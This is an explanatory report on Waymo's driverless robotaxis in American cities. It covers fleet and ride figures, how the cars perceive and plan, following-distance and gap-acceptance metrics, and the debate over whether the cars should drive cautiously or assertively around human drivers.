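# Waymo robotaxis in city traffic and how human drivers adapt to them

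## What a Waymo is and how it behaves in city traffic

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers order one with a phone app. The cars operate day and night in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and about a dozen other American cities. They follow traffic rules more closely than most human drivers do and seldom push into gaps in traffic.

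### How the service grew

Waymo began in 2009 as a research project inside Google and became a separate business under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. Alphabet is still the majority investor, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced a $16 billion funding round at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo appears to lose money, but outsiders can't be sure because Alphabet includes its results in a division called Other Bets. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

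Waymo's first paying passengers rode through the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, at the end of 2018, with an employee behind the wheel. Two years later the company removed the employee and opened the service to the public. Waymo introduced its service more slowly in San Francisco, which has hills, fog, trams, cyclists and delivery vans that stop wherever they can, than in Phoenix, where the streets are wide, dry and orderly. It gave rides to a selected group in San Francisco from 2021. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses ride services, allowed it to charge for driverless trips there at any hour, and in June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list, opening the service to anyone in the city. The service opened to the public in Los Angeles that November, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

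Waymo's expansion sped up in 2026. It opened Dallas and Houston to everyone in August, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed at the start of September, bringing the total to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By the end of October, Hong counted 15, with 15 more American cities on Waymo's list for future service. Waymo also enlarged its existing service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area by a total of about 650 square kilometres in one week of October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

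The newest figure for Waymo's fleet is 4,488 cars, the number covered by two safety recalls and apparently every Waymo in the country, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The most familiar model is a white Jaguar with a spinning sensor on the roof. A newer van, the Ojai, has been open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles since August, according to Washenko (2026) in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Waymo does not publish fleet numbers by city, but Bloomberg has estimated them, and Herger (2026) reported the estimates at the start of September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. The last column here divides the number of cars by area.

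| Area | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 860 | about 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | about 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | about 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | about 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | about 0.8 |

These averages are rough, and the one for the Bay Area is misleading. San Francisco makes up only about 120 square kilometres of that territory, but the cars go where the passengers are, so a driver downtown meets far more of them than a driver in the southern suburbs. Still, the table gives a fair idea of where human drivers have had the most and least practice with Waymos.

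Ride numbers are most reliable for California, because the CPUC collects them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 rides in the latest filing for September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, though only about 8% above the previous peak in April. Nationwide, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. That month its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it would pass one million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). That target looks hard to reach. If all 4,488 cars were as busy as the Californian ones, they would carry about 760,000 rides a week, and the newer cities are probably quieter.

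Waymo aims to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Distance is a better measure than rides of how often other drivers meet a Waymo. Waymo counts rider-only miles, which are miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, whether or not a passenger is aboard. It had driven 270 million of them by the end of June 2026 and now adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). It drove 33.3 million in California between July and September, and Hubbard calculated that the car had no rider on 47.9% of those miles. So nearly half of the Waymo traffic a Californian driver meets is cars heading to a passenger, repositioning or waiting for work.

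### What the car does while it drives

Before Waymo cars operate in a city, staff drive through it and build a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs, signals and speed limits. On the road, the car compares this map with what its sensors detect. Cameras detect colours, lights and signs. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure the distance and shape of objects around the car, in daylight or darkness. Radar measures how fast other objects are moving and works better in rain and fog.

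When a Waymo comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, the software first detects the van and classifies it as a stationary vehicle with its hazard lights on and its brake lights off. It might then predict that the van will probably stay where it is, that the driver may step out of the left door, and that an oncoming cyclist will reach the van in about four seconds. Next, it compares several paths, such as waiting behind the van or crossing the centre line before or after the cyclist, for safety, legality, progress and comfort. It chooses one and turns it into steering, braking and power. This cycle repeats many times a second, so the plan changes as soon as the cyclist slows or the van's brake lights come on.

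The difficult part is usually predicting whether a stopped van will move soon. A human driver who sees someone jog away from the van with a parcel knows the lane will stay blocked for a minute or two. Software has to infer this from sensor data, and a van at the back of a queue for a red light can look much like one making a delivery. If the software classifies a delivery van as queued, the car waits behind it, while the opposite mistake sends the car out past a line of waiting traffic.

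When the software cannot settle such a case, it sends a question to remote assistance staff, who watch the car's camera views. The question might be whether a row of cones closes the whole street or only one lane. The staff member answers or marks a path the car could follow. The car still does its own steering and braking, and it can reject a suggestion that conflicts with its sensor data. If none of this gets the car moving, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

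According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles, about one every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter. Any one car rarely stops this way, but Waymo's cars cover more than 350,000 miles a day in the state, so it happens about 1,750 times a day. The count doesn't include how long the stops last, which matters to the drivers waiting behind.

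### Level 4

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, using a standard from the professional body SAE International. The levels differ in who has to pay attention. At level 2, which includes most driver aids in private cars, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time and remains the driver. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when prompted. At level 4, an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software together, does all the driving within set limits of place, road type and weather. Nobody has to take over, because the system must bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Level 5 would be the same without those limits, but no such car exists.

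Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they drive without a human driver, but only within set limits. Waymo widens those limits when it opens a new district, and regulators can narrow them. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Days later, Waymo issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). By the time it filed the recalls, it had already stopped freeway trips nationwide. For now, Waymos carry passengers only on ordinary streets.

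### What a driver alongside sees

The most obvious thing about a Waymo to a driver following it is that it keeps to the speed limit. On most San Francisco streets the limit is 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), and plenty of people drive at 30 (48 km/h). The delay is shorter than it feels from behind. A kilometre takes 90 seconds at 40 km/h and 75 at 48, and the next red light often cancels the difference. But on a street with one lane each way, everyone queued behind the Waymo has to drive at its speed.

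A Waymo comes to a complete halt at stop signs, as California law requires, though many drivers in the state roll through. At a four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first, and drivers settle unclear cases by creeping forward, waving or making eye contact. A Waymo can creep forward but has no driver to wave or make eye contact, so other drivers have to judge what it will do from its movement and lights alone.

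A Waymo tends to signal well before it turns or changes lanes, which helps other drivers anticipate the move. It also tends to leave a generous gap to the car in front and to let pedestrians finish crossing before it moves.

Other habits annoy people more. A Waymo behind a double-parked vehicle may wait for a wide gap in oncoming traffic when a local driver would already have squeezed past. When the kerb is full, it may stop in the lane with its hazard lights on to pick up or drop off a passenger. Taxi and delivery drivers do this too, but a taxi driver who sees a bus behind can pull forward ten metres or tell the passenger to hurry.

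These are tendencies, and they vary with the street and the software version. Waymo has deliberately loosened some of them since 2025, so a 2023 description of the cars will not quite fit the ones on the road now.

### Four measures of space and time

Whether the space between two cars is generous or tight depends on speed, so researchers usually measure it in seconds. In this report, time headway is the number of seconds between the rear bumper of the car ahead clearing a point on the road and the following car reaching it. Some studies time from front bumper to front bumper, which adds about a third of a second at city speeds, so figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

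At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so a Waymo following 28 metres behind another car has a headway of two seconds. If the car in front brakes hard, noticing and reacting take up the first second or so, and the rest of the headway is margin.

Now suppose a driver in the next lane, also doing 50 km/h, moves into the middle of that space, directly in front of the Waymo. This is called a cut-in. The merging car is 4.5 metres long, which leaves just under 12 metres at either end and reduces the Waymo's headway from two seconds to about 0.85. To get back to two seconds, the Waymo has to drop back about 16 metres. If it does so gently, by slowing 5 km/h, this takes about twelve seconds. Meanwhile, everyone behind it slows too, and the space in front reopens for another driver to move into. If the Waymo had been following at one second, or 14 metres, the merging driver would have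 had less than five metres at each end, and most people would have stayed in their lane.

The accepted gap is the space a driver judges large enough to move into, whether crossing traffic or changing lanes. If oncoming cars arrive six seconds apart, a driver turning left who accepts a five-second gap goes at once, while one who needs eight seconds may wait until the light changes, with a line of cars behind.

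Researchers use time-to-collision to measure how close two cars are to hitting each other. It is the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking, which gives the time until impact if neither changes speed. Headway cannot show this, because cars travelling nose to tail at the same speed don't collide. Right after the cut-in above, the short headway looks alarming, but both cars are doing 50 km/h, so the distance is constant and there is no time-to-collision. If the merging driver then brakes to 30 km/h for a turn, the Waymo closes the 12-metre gap at 20 km/h, about 5.6 metres a second, and would hit the other car in roughly two seconds unless it braked.

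### Cautious, assertive or something else

Each habit on the list reflects a choice by Waymo's engineers, who could shorten the headway, accept a smaller gap at the left turn, or have the car pass the delivery van sooner. Researchers, regulators and drivers who get stuck behind the cars disagree about whether they should.

Some people want a Waymo to be cautious and above all predictable, because drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can plan around a car that does the same lawful thing every time. Others want it to be assertive, taking its turn and accepting the gaps a typical driver accepts, because a car that waits for complete certainty holds up traffic and confuses the people behind it. A third group worries that once people learn a Waymo always gives way, they will cut in front of it and take its turn at junctions, and that they will do this more the more it yields. A fourth group argues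 that both the debate over driving style and the low crash rates Waymo publishes leave out much of the cars' effect on a city, including blocked lanes, delayed buses and fire engines, and miles driven empty.

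## The case for cautious, predictable driving

People who want Waymos to stay cautious argue that predictable driving prevents crashes. Cars pass within a metre of each other all day without harm because each driver knows roughly what the other is about to do. It becomes dangerous when one driver does something unexpected, such as stopping for no visible reason, and the other has only a second or two to react. Traffic conflicts typically start this way, according to *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what road users owe each other. Four of its seven authors worked at Waymo, so the theory comes partly from an interested party.

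A car that always drives predictably may protect the people around it as well as its passengers. Drivers nearby who can foresee its next move don't need quick reflexes to stay clear of it, which most helps those who are tired or inexperienced.

### Speed and attention

A car has to stop for a child who runs into the street 20 metres ahead. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote a Consumer Reports figure of 132 feet (about 40 metres) for the average car's stopping distance from 60 miles per hour (97 km/h), so the car slows by about 9 metres per second every second once the brakes are on. The table uses the same braking rate at city speeds, for a driver who brakes one second after the child appears and for one who was looking at a phone and needs two seconds.

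| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Result at 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1 s | 11 m | 18 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 40 km/h | 2 s | 22 m | 29 m | Hits at 40 km/h |
| 48 km/h | 1 s | 13 m | 23 m | Hits at 28 km/h |
| 48 km/h | 2 s | 27 m | 37 m | Hits at 48 km/h |

A child can step into the road at a distance where an alert driver at the usual San Francisco limit of 40 km/h stops in time but an equally alert driver at 48 km/h does not. A driver who reacts late reaches the child before braking, so good brakes make no difference.

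A Waymo should avoid both speeding and the slow reactions of drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, told Claims Journal that to the institute's knowledge Waymos don't speed. Among drivers who died in American crashes in 2022, 30% had more than 0.08% alcohol in their blood, according to figures that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite. When the IIHS found in July 2026 that Waymos crash less often than people, its president, David Harkey, pointed to human impairment, drowsiness and lapses in attention in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's software doesn't get distracted, but it can still respond late when it misreads a scene.

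Attention alone would not prevent most crashes, though. The IIHS analysed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and warned in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that self-driving cars might avoid only about a third of them if they drove too much like people. Better perception and constant sobriety would almost certainly have prevented 34%, according to Streetsblog SF's *Autonomous Vehicles Really Aren’t Perfect* (2020). Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other planning errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes, according to AASHTO Journal's *Study*, an article from the association of state highway departments.

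Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, objected that the institute's estimate was too low. Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes* reported that the group put the avoidable share at 72% if the cars also refrained from speeding and breaking traffic laws. The estimates differ mostly because the institute assumed a car that perceives well but keeps human driving habits, while the group assumed one that perceives well and obeys the law. Both concern hypothetical vehicles, but together they make a good argument for caution, since more than a third of crashes seem to depend on how the developer chooses to make the car drive.

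### Following distance and early braking

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared traffic recorded by Waymo's cars with the written rules and found that road users broke the safe-distance rule more often, and by larger margins, than the speed limit. A Waymo that keeps a long gap is therefore leaving more room than nearby drivers often do, which gives it more time to respond when the car ahead brakes. In a 2026 study, Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

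The long gap also lets the car brake early, which helps the driver behind. Suppose a Waymo travelling at 40 km/h detects a queue and slows evenly to a stop over 30 metres. A distracted driver following one second behind brakes two seconds late, but can still stop in time using a little over a third of their car's full braking force. If the Waymo had detected the queue late and braked as hard as it could, it would have stopped in 7 metres, and the distracted driver would have hit it at 40 km/h before braking.

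### What one Waymo teaches about the next

Drivers can use what they learn from one Waymo to predict how others will behave, because the cars run the same company's software and are easy to recognise. Someone who has watched one stop fully at a stop sign can reasonably expect the next one to do it too, whereas knowing that a particular neighbour never signals doesn't help predict what the next driver will do. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list "uniform" beside "predictable" among the qualities that earlier researchers wanted from automated cars.

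The same uniformity means that a software update can make months of learning out of date. Epstein, in *Robotaxis*, celebrates that one update improves every car at once, whereas a human lesson improves one driver. But an update also changes how every car behaves, without warning the people around them. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that a Waymo waiting at a San Francisco crosswalk began to accelerate the moment a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had cleared the front of the car. He was "taken off guard", and guessed correctly that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive.

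### Surprise as the trigger

Traffic engineers used to assume that drivers had a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of the car ahead. Waymo's researchers think the time depends on what the driver was expecting. A driver who sees a red light ahead eases off before the car in front brakes, so there is no reaction time to measure. But if the driver expects the car in front to keep going, they have to notice that something is wrong and revise that expectation before braking.

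They tested this on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a study that had put cameras in volunteers' cars, keeping only cases where the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. For each one they marked when the first unexpected sign appeared and when it became plain that the gap was closing fast. The longer the interval between the two, the later the driver responded:

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × interval

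A driver would respond in about 0.9 seconds if evidence of a conflict builds up over half a second, and in about two seconds if it builds up over three. These estimates come from only 36 cases, and the fit is loose (a correlation of 0.55). In simulator experiments, drivers similarly took about one second on average to respond when the car ahead was close and braked hard, and about three when the danger developed slowly. Waymo tests its software against a benchmark from this work called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired human driver with eyes on the conflict.

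Head-on encounters also support this view. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers notice the oncoming car, wait to see what it will do, and then act. The paper criticises general reaction-time figures for ignoring this uncertainty. Drivers would presumably wait less if the other car's intentions were obvious.

Surprise can also be given a number. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, all three of them at Waymo, used a model that learns from recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle will be a moment later. One of their measures compares the likeliest outcome with what actually happened:

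surprise = ln(probability of the likeliest outcome ÷ probability of the actual outcome)

Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that a car will take its turn at a four-way stop and a 5% chance that it will wait. The surprise is zero if the car goes and ln(95 ÷ 5), or about 2.9, if it waits.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues (2023) propose that a traffic conflict requires both closeness and surprise. A cyclist who deliberately slips behind a moving car is close to it but not in conflict with it. In *Comparing Waymo’s ‘Surprise’-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, Mao (2026) similarly argues that headway and time-to-collision account for distance and speed but not for what people expected. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues illustrated their measures on only two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn. These examples show that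 the method can identify a surprising move, but not that cars that behave less surprisingly have fewer crashes.

### Which expectations count

Other drivers may predict that a car will speed and still think that it shouldn't. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call the prediction an empirical expectation and the judgment a normative one. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) illustrates the difference with drunk driving, which everyone knows happens but which is still unacceptable. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also describe "furtherance" expectations, which concern behaviour that would improve the roads beyond today's standard. They define good driving, which they call Drivership, as doing what society thinks a driver ought to do, within what is physically and technically possible. For example, nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop from 60 miles per hour in 75 feet when the average car needs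 132.

The idea grew out of "roadmanship", a term that Fraade-Blanar and other researchers introduced in 2018 for driving that creates no hazards and copes well with those other people create. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, adopts much the same standard but adds that an automated car should drive normally. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018) took normality further by measuring how people drive so that engineers could fit automated cars to the surrounding driving culture.

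The case for caution is least settled where drivers' habits differ from what they ought to do. Waymo's surprise model learns from what drivers do, while Drivership rests on what they ought to do, though the two mostly agree. A steady 40 km/h on a street where others do 48 may irritate people, but it doesn't surprise them for long, because both the model and the driver behind predict a car's next position partly from how it has been moving. In a neighbourhood where most people roll through stop signs, however, the driver behind a Waymo may well expect it to roll too, so a lawful full stop is correct by Drivership's standard but mildly surprising by the model's. Defenders of caution accept this because a car that copied its neighbours' habits would also copy the ones that cause crashes.

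### What people in San Francisco say

The most enthusiastic praise for robotaxis often comes from people outside a car. A cyclist who takes her daughter to school on an electric bike wrote in *Robotaxis* (2025) that she feels safer when the cars around her have no distracted, angry or drunk humans at the wheel. She said that robotaxis don't cut her off and that none has ever nearly killed her. She called her evidence anecdotal and advised readers to be very skeptical of research that the operators fund. Waymo says in *Advocacy Meets Innovation* that its cars leave cyclists at least three feet (0.9 metres) when passing and display a warning when a door may open.

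Some drivers also liked the cars' earlier, more cautious style, although it sounds less pleasant to drive behind than to encounter. Bindley describes how Waymos used to wait at a stop sign when another car arrived at the same time, and let in drivers trying to get around a turning car. Cossette Drossler, who lives in the city's Pacific Heights district, told Bindley that she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street. Drossler rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it is safe, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge that risk. Epstein, a visitor who rode in one, praised its "calm professionalism" and found the trip "truly unremarkable".

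*Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collected public comments from other people who called driverless cars "erratic, unpredictable" and complained that they signalled one way and went another. Several of these complaints name Cruise, a competitor that was then running robotaxis in San Francisco, so they don't all count against Waymo. All of this testimony comes from people who felt strongly enough to speak up, so it can't show how the typical driver feels, let alone who is safer.

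### A passive car can be unpredictable

A car is predictable when the people around it can foresee what it will do. A passive car, which yields and waits even where a typical driver would go, can be unpredictable. At the four-way stop described above, the driver on the other street expects the Waymo to go. When it waits, that driver hesitates, then starts to move just as the Waymo does, and both brake.

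*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports three low-speed contacts in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo car. The count covers real driving and simulations of what would have happened if a human had not taken over. Each time, the car had slowed and stopped just beforehand in a way the other person may not have expected, so its caution may have helped cause the contact.

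Defenders of cautious driving reply that hesitation is a software fault, not part of the style they want. A car can keep to the speed limit, leave a long gap and signal early, and still take its turn. The specialists interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated cars to behave like a predictable "good driver", but warned against over-caution that disrupts traffic.

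Another reply is that if every Waymo pauses before turning left, regular drivers will learn to expect the pause. This helps only if the cars are consistent, and it doesn't help a visitor from a city without them. The surprise measure can also miss inconsistency. If Waymos went half the time and waited half the time, the formula would give zero surprise for either, since both are equally likely, but the driver opposite still couldn't predict what the car would do. In a simulator study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers complained that the automated cars' intentions were unclear, and all of them reported changing their own driving in response. Some sped up to merge in front. The drivers tended to see those cars as aggressive, so both cautious and aggressive cars can be hard to read.

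The best reply from defenders of cautious driving is that a needless wait usually wastes a few seconds, while a needless advance can put someone in hospital. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues put safety above courtesy in Drivership, so a discourteous move can still count as good driving if it is safe, but an unsafe move never can. The reply works well for a car already standing at a junction, but much less well for one that stops without visible reason in moving traffic, because the driver behind then has to make the emergency stop that cautious driving was meant to spare them. People who favour a more assertive Waymo also argue that a car which takes its turn is more predictable.

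## The case for more assertive driving

In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively, and its managers defended the change in public.

### How Waymo explained the change

The change became widely known in June 2025, when David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, spoke to the San Francisco Chronicle. A forum thread, *Waymos are getting more assertive*, quotes long passages from the article. Waymo's staff had wanted the cars to obey every traffic law and deliver passengers in reasonable time, and Margines said they had expected to have to compromise between the two. They didn't have to, he said, because "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". He also said Waymo's data showed that the change had made the cars safer, according to the local news site SFist, which said it had not seen the data.

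Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, gave a more practical reason that December. He told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. In The Journal's podcast *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), Bindley said that Waymo had made the change over time through regular software updates. That makes it hard to compare the cars before and after the change.

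The idea goes back at least ten years. *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) quotes Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, describing its prototypes as "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents. Google had already taught the cars to edge over a double yellow line to pass a parked car or a slow mail van, and was working on making them creep forward at stop signs to show other drivers where they were going.

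In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the company's software now learns driving style partly by imitating recorded human driving. It is then trained in simulation, where a separate model that Waymo calls the critic rates its behaviour as good or bad. Waymo could presumably get the cars to accept shorter gaps in traffic by changing what the critic rewards.

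### Why a car that waits for certainty gets stuck

Roboticists have studied over-caution in robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. In its extreme form, which they call the freezing robot problem, the planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes needless movements. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the term to an automated car creeping across an intersection. Performance suffers well before a robot freezes. The paper cites one experiment in which a robot performed three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55.

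Suppose a Waymo needs to drive past ten people at the kerb, and its software gives each a 1% chance of stepping out. If they act independently, the chance that at least one steps out is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A planner that lets the car move only when the combined risk is below 2% would let it pass two of these people but not three. Beside a busy pavement, the car would wait until the crowd thinned out, which might take hours.

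Better prediction doesn't solve this by itself. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, unless it also has a model of how people and robots make room for each other. A driver joining a line of slow cars faces the same difficulty. No gap will open on its own, so the driver noses forward until somebody lets them in. One rider in the forum thread described a Waymo trying to cross three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic on Market Street. It signalled, but soon went around the block instead.

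To fix this, the software has to predict what people will do if the car moves. If the people at the kerb see the car coming and the chance that each person steps out falls to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 1%, and the car can go. But the car is then relying partly on their caution, and some people, such as small children, may not be cautious at all.

### A four-way stop

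If cars are queued on all four roads at a junction and one enters every three seconds, each road gets a turn every 12 seconds. A Waymo that waited until no other driver was about to move would never go while the queues lasted.

Skipping a turn at a four-way stop is a milder form of passivity, but it also delays traffic. If the Waymo lets a car from each of the other three roads go first, its next chance comes about nine seconds later, plus however long the other drivers take to realise that it isn't going. With five cars behind it, one skipped turn adds nearly a minute to the queue's combined wait. Defenders of caution are right that each needless wait is short, but on a busy street it delays many people.

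When two cars arrive together, the one on the right is supposed to go first. In practice the more assertive driver usually does, Bindley said in Alabama Public Radio's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). An assertive Waymo that followed the rule would go promptly when it was on the right and wait when it was on the left. This seems to be the strongest case for Margines's argument, since the car would be lawful, quick and easy to predict.

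The change can still surprise people who were used to Waymos waiting. Bindley was in a car that reached a four-way stop at about the same time as a Waymo, and everyone in her car gasped when the Waymo went first. She doesn't say which car was on the right, so the Waymo may have had the right of way.

### A double-parked van

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane on a street with a double yellow line. A driver shouldn't cross the line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Most people go around the truck, and Ludwick said Waymos now do the same.

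How long the Waymo waits depends on the gap it accepts. Suppose it starts from rest, accelerates gently at 1.5 metres per second every second, and needs 25 metres to pull out, pass the van and return to its lane. That takes just under six seconds, during which an oncoming car at 40 km/h covers 64 metres. The oncoming car must therefore be at least 89 metres, or eight seconds, away when the Waymo pulls out. Adding a two-second margin raises the required gap to ten seconds, and a five-second margin raises it to 13.

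If oncoming cars arrive at random, traffic engineers can calculate the average wait for a suitable gap:

average wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) ÷ q

Here q is the number of oncoming cars per second and T is the accepted gap in seconds.

| Oncoming cars per hour | Average wait for a 10-second gap | Average wait for a 13-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 s | 10 s |
| 600 | 16 s | 33 s |
| 900 | 35 s | 86 s |

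Requiring three extra seconds of margin before crossing oncoming traffic adds almost no delay on a quiet street but nearly a minute on a busy one. Actual waits would often be shorter, because oncoming drivers sometimes slow down to let a car through.

The margin also protects against mistakes. If the Waymo accepts the ten-second gap and the oncoming car is doing 48 km/h when the software estimated 40, the two cars end the manoeuvre about 9 metres apart instead of 22. A Waymo measures speed with radar and should rarely be that wrong, so it can probably safely leave a smaller margin than a person who judges speed by eye.

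### Grading a driving style

People who argue over whether a Waymo is too timid or too pushy often have no common scale for judging it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one at Mcity, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware, an open-source level 4 system, mostly in a simulated copy of Mcity's test track. Autoware isn't Waymo's software and may not perform the same way, so its grades don't apply to Waymo. But the method would work on any car, because testers only have to measure how the car moves.

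They sorted each measurement into five grades. The table gives the boundaries for three of the measures they used.

| Grade | Headway while following | Time between a pedestrian clearing the car's path and the car entering it | Space left behind a stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | under 0.5 s | under 1 s | contact |
| Assertive | 0.5–0.9 s | 1–1.5 s | up to 1 m |
| Normal | 0.9–2.2 s | 1.5–2 s | 1–3 m |
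| Conservative | 2.2–3 s | 2–5 s | 3–5 m |
| Ultra-conservative | over 3 s | 5 s or more | over 5 m |

Autoware was ultra-conservative when it followed another car. Over 120 runs, its headway ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5, nearly four times the top of the normal range. It stopped about 7.5 metres behind the car ahead, leaving room for another car in between. In 140 of 150 crosswalk runs, it waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. In about two-thirds of cases, it also kept too far back from a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane, much as people complained that Waymos did behind delivery vans.

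"Normal" here mostly means what human drivers do. The three-second headway that driving manuals recommend is at the very top of the conservative range, so a car that followed the manuals would be rated as timid. Liu and colleagues also set some boundaries using their own engineering judgment, including those for how much space a car leaves around a pedestrian.

Autoware's caution did not make it safe, because long gaps can't make up for software that misreads a scene or responds badly to it. In 8 of 14 tests, it collided in at least one run, and in simulated city traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it never steered aside and collided in 71% of runs.

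Two of the faults bear directly on assertiveness. In one run, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. It was yielding to a car on the cross street that had a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. In roundabouts, when Autoware had the right of way, it didn't react to drivers pushing in until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes. A good assertive car has to take its turn, but give it up when the other driver clearly isn't going to yield.

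Margines showed the Chronicle a video in which a Waymo managed this. The car had the right of way and was crossing an intersection in Austin on a rainy night when a sedan came out from behind a truck into its path. The Waymo braked hard, swerved left, steered back and tapped its horn. Because Waymo chose the clip, it shows how the company wants its cars to drive but not how often they drive that way.

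### What people in San Francisco noticed

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has long studied Waymos, took three rides with a Chronicle reporter one Friday in May 2025, over the hills of Noe Valley, past cyclists in the Presidio and through difficult left turns in the Sunset district. Riggs noted "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" than before. At one crossing the car began to roll before the pedestrian had reached the far pavement, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. Nobody published the timing, which is needed to judge how aggressive the move was. On the scale that Liu and colleagues use, a gap of half a second between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car entering it is aggressive, and a gap of 1.7 seconds is normal.

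Passengers were the most obvious beneficiaries of more assertive driving. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better, though they sometimes startle her by passing so close to other cars.

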